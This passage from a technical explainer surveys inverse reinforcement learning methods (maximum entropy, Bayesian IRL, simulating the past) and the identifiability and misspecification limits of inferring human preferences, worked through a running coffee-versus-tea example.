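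where f(path) lists how much of each feature the path contains, θ holds the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole paths instead of single choices. The algorithm finds θ as follows:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Work backwards from the destination, adding up exp(reward) over all the paths that continue from each state. These sums give the probability of each action.
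3. Work forwards from the start to calculate how often the model would visit each state, and so how much of each feature it expects.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that is more common in the record than in the model's expectations, and lower the weight of any that is less common. Repeat from step 2 until the two agree.

With a weight of zero on coffee, the model predicts five coffees in ten days. The record has eight, so the algorithm raises the weight until the model predicts eight. That weight is ln 4, which equals the utility gap between the drinks under Boltzmann choice with β = 1.

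Modelling choices between whole paths can give different probabilities from modelling choices between actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A path model gives each route a probability of one third. An action model, which applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction, gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues consider the action model's result a flaw, because the best route may not be the most probable one. But if the two overlapping routes differ only in which side of a square they go round, the action model's result seems more natural. The path model then has the same problem as in the coffee example, where adding a second jar made coffee look more popular.

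Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, but the method learned weights for only 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of left turns. It trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

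| Model | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The model predicts real drivers' choices substantially better than the fastest route does. This doesn't show that the weights measure what drivers want, because somebody who avoids left turns out of habit would produce the same weights as somebody who dislikes them. The model also fits one set of weights to all 25 drivers.

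### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The two previous methods return a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability distribution over reward functions, which is what Dewey's P₂ requires. Their pool of candidates consists of every possible list of rewards for the states, up to some maximum size. They assume that the person is trying to maximise reward, isn't exploring, and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to

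exp(α × Q\*(s, a, R))

Here Q\*(s, a, R) is the total reward the person can expect after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on, and α plays the role of β. The designers choose the prior, which can favour, for example, rewards near zero or a few high rewards that stand for goals. With one such prior and a fully known optimal policy, the most probable reward function is the one that Ng and Russell's program returns.

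Nobody can list every candidate, so an algorithm called PolicyWalk takes a random walk among them. It starts at a random list of rewards and computes the best policy for it. At each step, it picks a neighbouring list, checks whether the current policy is still optimal, and computes a new one if it isn't. If the neighbour is more probable than the current list, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current list's. Over a long walk, the share of time spent at each candidate approaches its posterior probability.

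In the earlier coffee example, the utility of coffee minus the utility of tea could be +1, 0 or −1. The record is about six times as probable under +1 as under 0. The walk always accepts a proposed move from 0 to +1, accepts the reverse move about one time in six, and accepts a move from 0 to −1 less than 2 per cent of the time. In the long run, it spends about 86 per cent of its time at +1, which matches the posterior probability that Bayes' rule gave directly.

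Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of simulated agent stopped learning just before it found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method, and its policies lost less reward.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, when all rewards are equally probable beforehand, the walk converges quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as the number of states grows. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the best policy, so they say the shrinking limit is no real restriction. But with α fixed, smaller rewards also make choices look more random. The proof therefore covers cases where the record can't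 favour one candidate very strongly over another, which are the easiest cases for a random walk.

| Method | Assumption about the person | What decides between candidates | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Always acts optimally | Biggest lead over the next-best action, few non-zero rewards | One reward function |
| Maximum entropy | Better paths are exponentially more probable | Matching feature counts with no further preference | One set of weights |
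| Bayesian | Better actions are exponentially more probable, and the policy never changes | The prior | A distribution over reward functions |

### What the computation costs

A kitchen described by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether the kettle is on and whether there is any milk, has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. Each extra feature doubles the number. The transition table in Ng and Russell's formula would need a row and a column for every state. The largest worlds in Ramachandran and Amir's tests had about a thousand states, which is what ten such features would produce.

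The Bayesian method can also be slow, because computing Q\* means solving a planning problem over all these states, and each new candidate may require a new solution. If each plan takes a minute, ten thousand candidates take about a week. PolicyWalk still has to plan, but it saves time by starting each new plan from the previous one, which usually needs only small changes.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids most of this by walking among values instead of rewards. Computing values from rewards requires planning, but computing rewards from values takes only a subtraction for each state. If a state is worth 10 in total, the best next state is worth 9 and γ is 0.9, then the state's reward is 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. The method scales better than PolicyWalk and also works when states vary continuously. It still requires knowing how actions affect the world,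 and it doesn't prevent the growth in the number of states.

Using features reduces the number of unknowns, as it did for the taxi drivers, but the learner can find only the values that somebody included as features. Ziebart and colleagues also saved time by comparing each trip only with other reasonably good routes. This works if drivers are sensible, but the learner can infer little from a very strange route.

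For larger worlds, researchers usually replace the tables with neural networks that estimate policies and values. These can handle camera images and robot joints, but they are no longer guaranteed to find the best answer. As Zhu and colleagues point out, most such methods may settle on a solution that is better only than similar ones, and a second run can produce a different solution. This is a serious problem for a neuroscientist who wants to know what an animal finds rewarding, and presumably also for an AI that will act on the result.

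### Simulating the past

All of these methods require observing the person act, but *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) shows how to infer preferences from a single look at a room that someone has been using. In its example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the fragile vase is still intact, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

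Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), computes the probability of the present state s₀ by adding up all the ways in which Alice could have produced it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₜ) × π(a₋ₜ | s₋ₜ, θ) × T(s₋ₜ₊₁ | s₋ₜ, a₋ₜ) × … × π(a₋₁ | s₋₁, θ) × T(s₀ | s₋₁, a₋₁)

The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that starts t steps ago and ends in s₀. The first factor is the probability of the starting state. For each step, π is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with reward weights θ takes the action, and T is the probability that the action leads to the next state in the sequence. RLSP looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable.

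Suppose a learner never saw the ten choices of drink, but knows that ten days have passed and finds eight portions of coffee and two tea bags missing. The person could have made these drinks in 45 different orders. If the person makes coffee with probability p each day, each order has probability p⁸(1 − p)², so the total probability is 45 × p⁸(1 − p)². The 45 is the same for every candidate utility function and cancels in Bayes' rule, so the learner reaches the same conclusion about coffee and tea as if it had watched. But it doesn't know the order of the drinks, so it can't detect a pattern such as tea every fifth day.

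For the vase, suppose Alice has three equally short routes across the room and one of them breaks it. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives a crossing with probability 2/3. If breaking it lowers her utility by 2 points and β is 1, that probability rises to 2 / (2 + e⁻²), or about 0.94. One crossing is therefore weak evidence, but the vase survives ten crossings with probability of about 0.52 if she cares and 0.017 if she doesn't. A robot that began with even odds and saw the vase intact after ten crossings would be 97 per cent sure that she cares.

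Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds against three other robots. One optimized only for its stated task. The other two were also penalized for side effects, one for changing any feature of the room and the other for making states harder to reach.

| Test | Task only | Penalty for change | Penalty for unreachable states | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
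| Moving toy train that the robot could crush | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, as stated in the task | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, not stated in the task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

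The robot that avoided all change crushed the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple test, the basket had gained two apples since Alice started, so the RLSP robot kept picking. In the battery tests, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running. RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the evidence barely distinguishes the two explanations.

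The failure in the last row follows from the formula. If none of Alice's sensible routes passes the vase, it survives whether or not she cares about it, so its survival is no evidence either way, and the robot breaks it. When RLSP didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase because it considered starting points from which she would have passed it. Not knowing improved its behaviour only because the possible starting points happened to include those.

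RLSP also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too long, an unbroken vase looks like even stronger evidence of care, but two apples in a hundred steps suggest she isn't very interested in them. Some preferences leave no such trace. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but human action didn't put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer this preference.

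Adding up every possible past is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with samples. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict the action the person just took and another to predict the state before that action. Starting from the observed state, these networks generate a plausible past. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the beginning of that past, using the best policy for its current reward weights. It raises the weights of features that are more common in the backward simulation than in the forward one, and repeats. Another network learns the features from general experience of the environment.

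The tests used simulated robots. A policy trained on the true reward supplied one or more snapshots, and the researchers scored what Deep RLSP learned from them by the true reward. They compared it with a much simpler method that just rewards states for resembling the snapshot, and with GAIL, an imitation method that also saw the robot's action. These are the average scores with one snapshot:

| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemble the snapshot | GAIL |
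|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged robot hops forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP can learn something useful from one snapshot, but simulating the past doesn't explain most of its success. The simpler method did better on three of the four tasks. A snapshot of these robots includes the speed of every joint, so one of a running cheetah already shows that it is running and in which direction. Deep RLSP did clearly better than the simpler method when the cheetah balanced on its front leg, although the researchers judged this by watching videos.

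Lindner and colleagues found the backward-looking networks hard to train, and limited the simulated pasts to at most ten steps because errors build up. Ten steps of a robot's movement is very short compared with the years of activity that shape a home. The algorithm also assumes that one person arranged everything, but most homes have several occupants. If Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, an algorithm of this kind may infer that he likes it messy.

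### Learning how much each value matters

Recent work often gives the learner a list of values, so it only has to learn how much each one matters. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, does this in two stages. First, a neural network learns what each value means in practice from pairs of action sequences, where each pair is labeled with a number for how much better one sequence serves that value than the other. Then maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights on these values that best explain a particular agent's behavior.

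Two simulations tested this method. In one, a firefighter in a world of 1,200 states weighs professionalism against saving as many people as possible. In the other, travellers cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The first stage used 10,000 comparisons for each value in the firefighter world and 7,000 in the road network. The learned meanings of the values ranked new pairs correctly more than 98 per cent of the time for the firefighter and every time for the travellers.

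In the second stage, the algorithm inferred the firefighter's weights to within 0.002 of their true values. For the travellers, it reproduced the routes perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong. One traveller's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so someone who cares only about time and comfort takes the same roads as someone who also cares a little about fuel.

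This would matter if the city built a road that broke the pattern. Suppose a new road is as comfortable as the old one and raises a trip's efficiency score by 1, but lowers its sustainability score by 4. The real traveller would gain 0.67 by taking it, and so would take it. Under the inferred weights, the road is worth 0.45 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.15, so a car using those weights to choose for the traveller would avoid it.

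The tests were also easier than real use would be. All the agents were programs whose values were weighted in the way the method assumes. The researchers fitted the weights to these programs' complete policies rather than to a limited sample of their journeys, and they calculated the numerical comparisons from the true rewards. With real travellers, people would have to supply those comparisons, perhaps by rating each route's sustainability on a scale.

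### Hidden motives in human choices

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studied how people infer one another's values. In its game, a chooser picks one of two options, each of which gives some points to the chooser and some to another player, who has no say. A predictor guesses what the chooser will do, sees the choice and guesses again in the next round. Each of the four payoffs is a random whole number from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games.

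One of the utility functions they describe is

U = V × own^γ + W × other^γ − A × max(other − own, 0)^γ − G × max(own − other, 0)^γ

where "own" and "other" are the two players' points. V is self-interest, W altruism, A the dislike of being behind (envy) and G the dislike of being ahead (guilt). The exponent γ, which has nothing to do with the earlier discount factor, describes how strongly large amounts count. The model starts with a probability distribution over these numbers and uses Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula to update it after each choice.

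A single choice often fits several motives. Suppose γ and V are both 1, and somebody chooses 3 points for each player over 5 for themselves and 1 for the other. Pure altruism explains this if W is above 1, and pure guilt explains it if G is above 0.5. A choice between giving the other player 3 points or 5, where the chooser gets 1 point either way, can separate the two motives. An altruist gives the other player 5, while somebody with only guilt has no reason to prefer either option. Random payoffs produce many such cases, which is an advantage over watching people in daily life.

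The Bayesian model captured participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives and better than more than 15,000 models that sort people into a fixed set of types. This held both for human choosers and for programmed ones, whose true utilities the researchers knew. Stanley and colleagues also compared 526 possible utility functions for the choosers and selected one with seven parameters. Under this function, most people put positive weight on a stranger's points but about nine times as much on their own.

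Choosers disliked being ahead more than they disliked being behind, while predictors initially expected the opposite. This matters for studies that use human judgement as the standard for an inference algorithm, as Evans and colleagues did, because people may start with a mistaken idea of what others want even if they update their beliefs sensibly.

Even this small problem takes a lot of computation if the model considers every combination of parameters. With nine possible values for each of seven parameters, it must update almost 4.8 million combinations after every choice. Stanley and colleagues instead keep a much smaller random sample of combinations and reweight it. In simulations, the results correlated with those of the full calculation at above 0.993. The game requires no planning and is designed to leave out reputation, revenge and promises. A learner watching two colleagues share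 an office would have to handle all of these.

### Comparisons and language models

Reward models, which developers use to train language models on human feedback, apply the same choice formula to judgements that people are asked to make. A person compares two answers, and the difference between the answers' rewards determines the probability that the person prefers the first. When the learner asks for judgements instead of observing choices, it doesn't have to work out what the person was planning, and it can ask about options the person would never choose. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that someone who always takes the best of three options never reveals which of the other two they prefer. But these judgements show what people approve of when asked, which may differ from what they would choose or what would be good for them.

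Researchers can also fit utilities to the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, and showed each pair in both orders. They fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. A single utility function explained the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. The fitted utilities also implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country.

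Critics doubt that such choices reveal stable values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences language models express can change a great deal with the format of the question. Showing each pair of options in both orders accounts for order effects, since a model that always picks the first option will come out as indifferent, but it doesn't account for changes in wording or the lack of an option to call two outcomes equal. A better test would be whether the fitted utilities predict what a model does during a task, when nobody is asking about its preferences.

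## Checking how much the record settles

An algorithm given the ten-day record might return a utility of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea. We should then ask which other numbers would explain the choices equally well. If we know the form of the choice model, we can answer this exactly, and the answer depends on how the learner will use the numbers.

### What perfect data leave open

Suppose the learner knows exactly how often the person makes each drink in every situation. It still can't recover a single reward function.

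Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the agent's choices if the number of steps is fixed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that this condition matters. A traveller who loses 1 point per minute prefers a 20-minute trip to a 30-minute one. If we add 2 points to every minute, the traveller prefers the longer trip, which now scores 30 points while the shorter one scores 20.

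Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either. Under Boltzmann choice, the learner can infer the scale from the data only if it knows β.

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It adds

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number.

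Suppose caffeine withdrawal always gives the person a headache the morning after a tea, and they never have one the morning after a coffee. The two states are "headache" and "no headache", and γ is 0.9. In the first reward function, coffee is worth 1, tea is worth 0, and headaches don't matter. The second is the first plus shaping, with a potential of 2 for a headache and 0 for no headache.

| Morning | Drink | First function | Added by shaping | Second function |
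|---|---|---|---|---|
| No headache | Coffee | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No headache | Tea | 0 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Headache | Coffee | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Headache | Tea | 0 | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 |

The second function describes someone who prefers tea, by 1.8 to 1, but usually drinks coffee to avoid a headache that lowers utility by 2 points. Choosing tea gains 0.8 today and loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 tomorrow, so coffee is ahead by 1, as in the first function. With β = 1, both people make coffee on 73 per cent of days and are equally likely to produce the ten-day record or any longer one.

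*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why. The choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the long-run values of the actions in a state, and shaping changes all those values by the same amount. Here, it lowers both by 2 on mornings with a headache. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a person of this general kind in a single environment, the only ambiguities are shaping and changes to rewards in situations the person never reaches.

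Researchers often choose between such functions by convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Because a convention isn't evidence about which function is true, a learner that always assigns tea a reward of 0 will return the first function even when the second is true.

### Harmless and removable ambiguity

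In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish representational ambiguity, which no experiment could remove, from ambiguity that more environments can remove. Representational ambiguity includes the utility function's units and zero point, which they consider superficial because changing them would not change the person's behavior in any environment. It also includes the possibility that the person is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent person might do anything.

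They call the removable kind experimental. In their example, an agent in a maze always walks to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen the route. Adding walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, it must value y. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no other rewards on the way, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

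Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For each remaining state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states, about 27 environments would be enough to place every state to within a hundredth of the range from worst to best.

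They concede that nobody has this much control, so they also tested an experimenter who could only build walls. The simulated agent lived on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. When the learner saw only one maze, its largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points, even in the best of many attempts. An algorithm that chose each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible reduced this error to 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The agent always acted optimally and the learner saw its whole policy, so experiments on people would need many more observations.

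### A second environment or discount rate

Potential shaping belongs to the removable kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what removes it. They model a person who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, which leads to a version of Boltzmann choice where λ is 1/β. For any policy π that sometimes takes every action, and any numbers v(s) that we care to assign to the states, exactly one reward function makes π the person's policy and v(s) the long-run value of each state:

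f(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

T gives the probability of each next state s′. The headache example has four unknown rewards, one for each drink on each kind of morning, but the policy gives only two numbers, the probability of coffee on each kind of morning, so we can choose the two values freely. If we set them equal, we get the first function, apart from a constant. If we make the headache state worth 2 less, we get the second. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in effect set all the values equal, which amounts to assuming the person cares only about the present.

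Their main theorem concerns two agents with the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Observing both policies identifies the reward up to a constant if the two settings are different enough, meaning that no shaping, other than adding a constant, changes the rewards in the same way in both.

A painkiller that prevents the headaches would provide a second environment. So would a different discount rate, either in the same person or in someone with the same tastes. All three settings below satisfy the theorem's condition, but some would distinguish the two functions much faster than others. The last column gives roughly the average number of days of choices needed to favour the true function by 20 to 1, starting from even odds.

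| Second setting | Coffee under first function | Coffee under second function | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller prevents headaches | 73.1% | 31.0% | 8 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 73.1% | 55.0% | 43 |
| Discount factor of 0.89 | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76,000 |

The last row would take about 200 years. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, when two settings are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for identifying the reward from two or three environments, or from two discount rates in one environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that the inferred reward works in a new environment, even if they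 don't fully identify the reward.

### What each use requires

A learner that will only pour drinks in the same kitchen doesn't need to know about the headaches, because coffee is the best choice there under both functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which ambiguities matter for which purposes, bringing together several of their earlier papers. Assuming the model is correct, their results for the standard choice models are as follows.

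| Use of the inferred reward | Person acts optimally | Boltzmann choice or maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same environment | Safe if the learner sees every optimal action | Safe |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | Not safe, except for a single choice between two options | Safe |
| Act where actions have different effects, or with a different discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee |

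The ranking matters when the best policy isn't available, for example because the coffee has run out. Random mistakes help reveal the ranking, because a Boltzmann chooser makes the second-best drink more often than the third.

The last row is bad news for value learning, which is supposed to work in new situations. Skalse and Abate prove that there is no guarantee even if the new environment is almost identical to the old one. For any change in the effects of actions or in the discount factor, the functions that fit the old behaviour include some that rank policies in nearly opposite ways in the new setting. (For the discount factor, they exclude environments where actions never affect what happens next.)

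This follows from the arithmetic of shaping. Tea could be worth 900 and a headache −1,000. With γ = 0.9, coffee is still ahead by 1 − 900 + 900 = 1, so this function fits the record as well as the others. If γ falls to 0.89, the difference becomes 1 − 900 + 890 = −9, and tea becomes the better choice under this function.

A change in the effects of actions can do the same when outcomes involve chance. Suppose tea causes a headache half the time, and the reward for drinking it depends on whether the person gets a headache. The person's choices reveal only the average reward. An average of 0 could come from a reward of 0 either way, or from −1,000 with a headache and +1,000 without. If the chance of a headache falls from 50 to 49.9 per cent, the second pair of rewards gives tea an average of 2, which is more than coffee's 1.

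Nobody would seriously conclude from this evidence that a headache is worth −1,000, and a prior that favours small rewards would nearly exclude that value. The theorem therefore shows that when transfer succeeds, it does so partly because of the prior or some other restriction on the candidates. It doesn't show that transfer usually fails. Anyone judging an inferred function should ask what that restriction was.

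### Small errors in the choice model

So far the learner has used the right choice model. Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong the model can be before the learner draws the wrong conclusions. If the model assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any error can lead to wrong conclusions. A learner using the Boltzmann model still identifies the best policy if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often, whatever the exact probabilities. It ranks all policies correctly only if the error is confined to β. The smoker who wants to quit doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because the action they take most often isn't the best one.

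To measure partial errors, Skalse and Abate define a distance between reward functions. They remove the differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescale the functions to the same size, and halve the distance between the results. The final distance ranges from 0, for functions that rank policies identically, to 1, for functions that rank them in opposite ways. It is small exactly when the worst-case regret is small as a share of the range between the best and worst policies.

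By this measure, even a tiny mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions can produce an error of at least 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as for transfer. If the person's true discount factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.91, the learner can explain the choices by valuing tea at 910 and a headache at −1,000. With the true factor, those values favor tea by 9 points.

A slight error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. Somebody who gains 0.001 from having coffee instead of tea makes coffee on 50.025 per cent of days, and somebody with the opposite preference makes it on 49.975 per cent. Skalse and Abate note that their proof of this result relies on almost indifferent people, who may be rare. The result also seems less worrying because their distance measure ignores how much is at stake, and giving an almost indifferent person the wrong drink does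 them almost no harm.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they prove a negative result for continuous actions, such as how much milk to pour. For any record, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The construction is contrived, because it requires someone who especially likes exactly the amounts of milk in the record and otherwise behaves as the model predicts.

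Their positive result excludes such people by assuming that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means roughly that as an option's reward rises, the option can't become less attractive and then more attractive again. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities

The constant c measures how sharply the choices distinguish between different parameters, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the true difference in utility between coffee and tea is 1, the person's β is 1.1, and the learner assumes a β of 1. If the difference can't exceed 2 in either direction, c is about 0.105 and the divergence is about 0.00096. The bound then limits the typical error to 0.14. The learner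 will infer a difference of 1.1, so the actual error is 0.1.

The bound is much less useful for a wrong discount factor. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. The divergence between choosing coffee 73 per cent of the time and choosing it half the time is 0.11, so this limit rules out almost nothing.

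Their experiments are better evidence. In three 8-by-4 grids, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some of the people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too steeply. The learner's model included neither error, and it inferred the goal's value from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner used 10,000 observations to infer which of 32 possible positions the landing pad was in. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the choice model, and small errors in the model never led to very large errors in the reward.

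Hong and colleagues then collected landings by 10 real people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. They trained a program to imitate these people and gave the learner a series of models, each a blend of near-optimal play and the imitation. The learner inferred the position more accurately as the share of imitation rose. But adding more of the imitation brought the model steadily closer to how the people played, and partial corrections may not do that in practice. For example, a psychologist who corrects one bias and overlooks another may not improve the inference at all.

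Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for comparing parameters directly, for assuming that only one reward function fits best, and for leaving it unclear how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where it fails. The two sets of results are still compatible, because the theorems let every transition have its own reward, while the learner in the experiments had only one unknown number to find. That learner couldn't compensate for a wrong discount factor by assigning a headache a reward of −1,000. An inferred function with three parameters therefore deserves more trust than one with three million, if there is independent reason to think the three parameters are the right ones.

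*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming Boltzmann choice for a person with some other bias made the inferred utility function much less accurate. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better results.

### Why good predictions are not enough

The usual test of a fitted model is to hide some of the data and see whether the model predicts them. Here we can fit the model to days 1 to 8 and predict days 9 and 10. The first eight days contain seven coffees, so a Boltzmann model predicts coffee with probability 7/8 each day and gives the actual outcome, coffee then tea, a probability of 7/8 × 1/8, or 0.11. Someone who had guessed by day 8 that the person makes tea every fifth day would have given that outcome a probability of 1, so the hidden days favour the pattern over the Boltzmann model by about 9 to 1.

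So the test is informative about behaviour, but it can't distinguish the function in which headaches don't matter from the one in which they subtract 2 points, because both give the same predictions for every hidden day. Shah and colleagues found in their grids that a learner can even predict behaviour best when it has recovered almost none of the reward.

Cao and colleagues connect this to an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People adapt their decisions to their circumstances, so a rule that describes their past decisions may stop working when a policy changes those circumstances. Testing the rule on hidden days from the same kitchen doesn't check for this problem.

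**New environments.** A better test is to change the circumstances and write down each candidate function's prediction beforehand. With the painkiller, the first function predicts coffee on 73 per cent of days and the second on 31 per cent. If the two functions start out equally probable and the person then makes three coffees and seven teas in ten days, the second becomes about 56 times as probable as the first. The test assumes that the painkiller changes nothing else the person cares about.

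Some days' choices distinguish between candidate explanations much better than others. Suppose one candidate is that a person prefers coffee by 1 point, with β = 1, and the other is that they always make tea on every fifth day and coffee otherwise. A coffee on any of days 11 to 14 favours the pattern by a factor of 1.4. A tea on day 15 favours it by a factor of 3.7, and a coffee on day 15 refutes it. An experimenter who can watch only one more day should watch day 15.

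None of these days shows how much the person likes tea relative to anything except coffee. We could learn more with Amin and Singh's gambles, by offering the person a choice between tea for certain and a lottery that gives coffee with probability q and plain hot water otherwise. If water has a utility of 0 and coffee 1, and the person usually takes the tea when q is 0.5 but the lottery when q is 0.75, then tea's utility is between 0.5 and 0.75. A Boltzmann chooser will choose inconsistently when q is near tea's true utility, so we would have to repeat the offers.

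**Several choice models.** For the last check, we refit the same ten choices under different assumptions about how the person chooses and see whether the conclusion still holds. In each row below, the learner starts with equal probabilities that the person prefers coffee, prefers tea or likes them equally. In the Boltzmann rows, a preference means a difference of 1 point.

| Assumed choice model | Probability that the person prefers coffee |
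|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.856 |
| Takes the preferred drink 90% of the time | 0.815 |
| Takes the preferred drink 70% of the time | 0.837 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, but thought the coffee had run out on days 5 and 10 | 0.954 |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | 0.000002 |
| Gives in to the less preferred drink 80% of the time | 0.0002 |

The first four rows agree, so the exact form and rate of the slips hardly matter. In the fifth, the drinks tie, as before, because the learner can't consider differences smaller than 1 point. In the sixth, the person seems to prefer tea, which is an example of the familiar problem of unknown biases. Anyone judging the claim that this person prefers coffee now knows to check first whether the person is trying to drink less of it.

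## Acting on the inferred utility function

On day 11, the learner has to choose between making coffee and tea. Using Boltzmann choice with β = 1, it assigns a probability of 0.856 to coffee being better by 1 point, 0.142 to a tie and 0.002 to tea being better by 1 point. Dewey's rule averages over these candidates, so coffee's expected advantage is 0.856 − 0.002 = 0.854 points, and the learner makes coffee.

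### A common unit for the candidates

As with the sandwich drone, this answer depends on the units of the candidate utility functions. If we multiply the tea function by 1,000, tea's average utility exceeds coffee's by 1,000 × 0.002 − 0.856 = 1.144 points, and the learner makes tea for somebody who almost certainly prefers coffee. Any multiplier above about 400 puts tea ahead.

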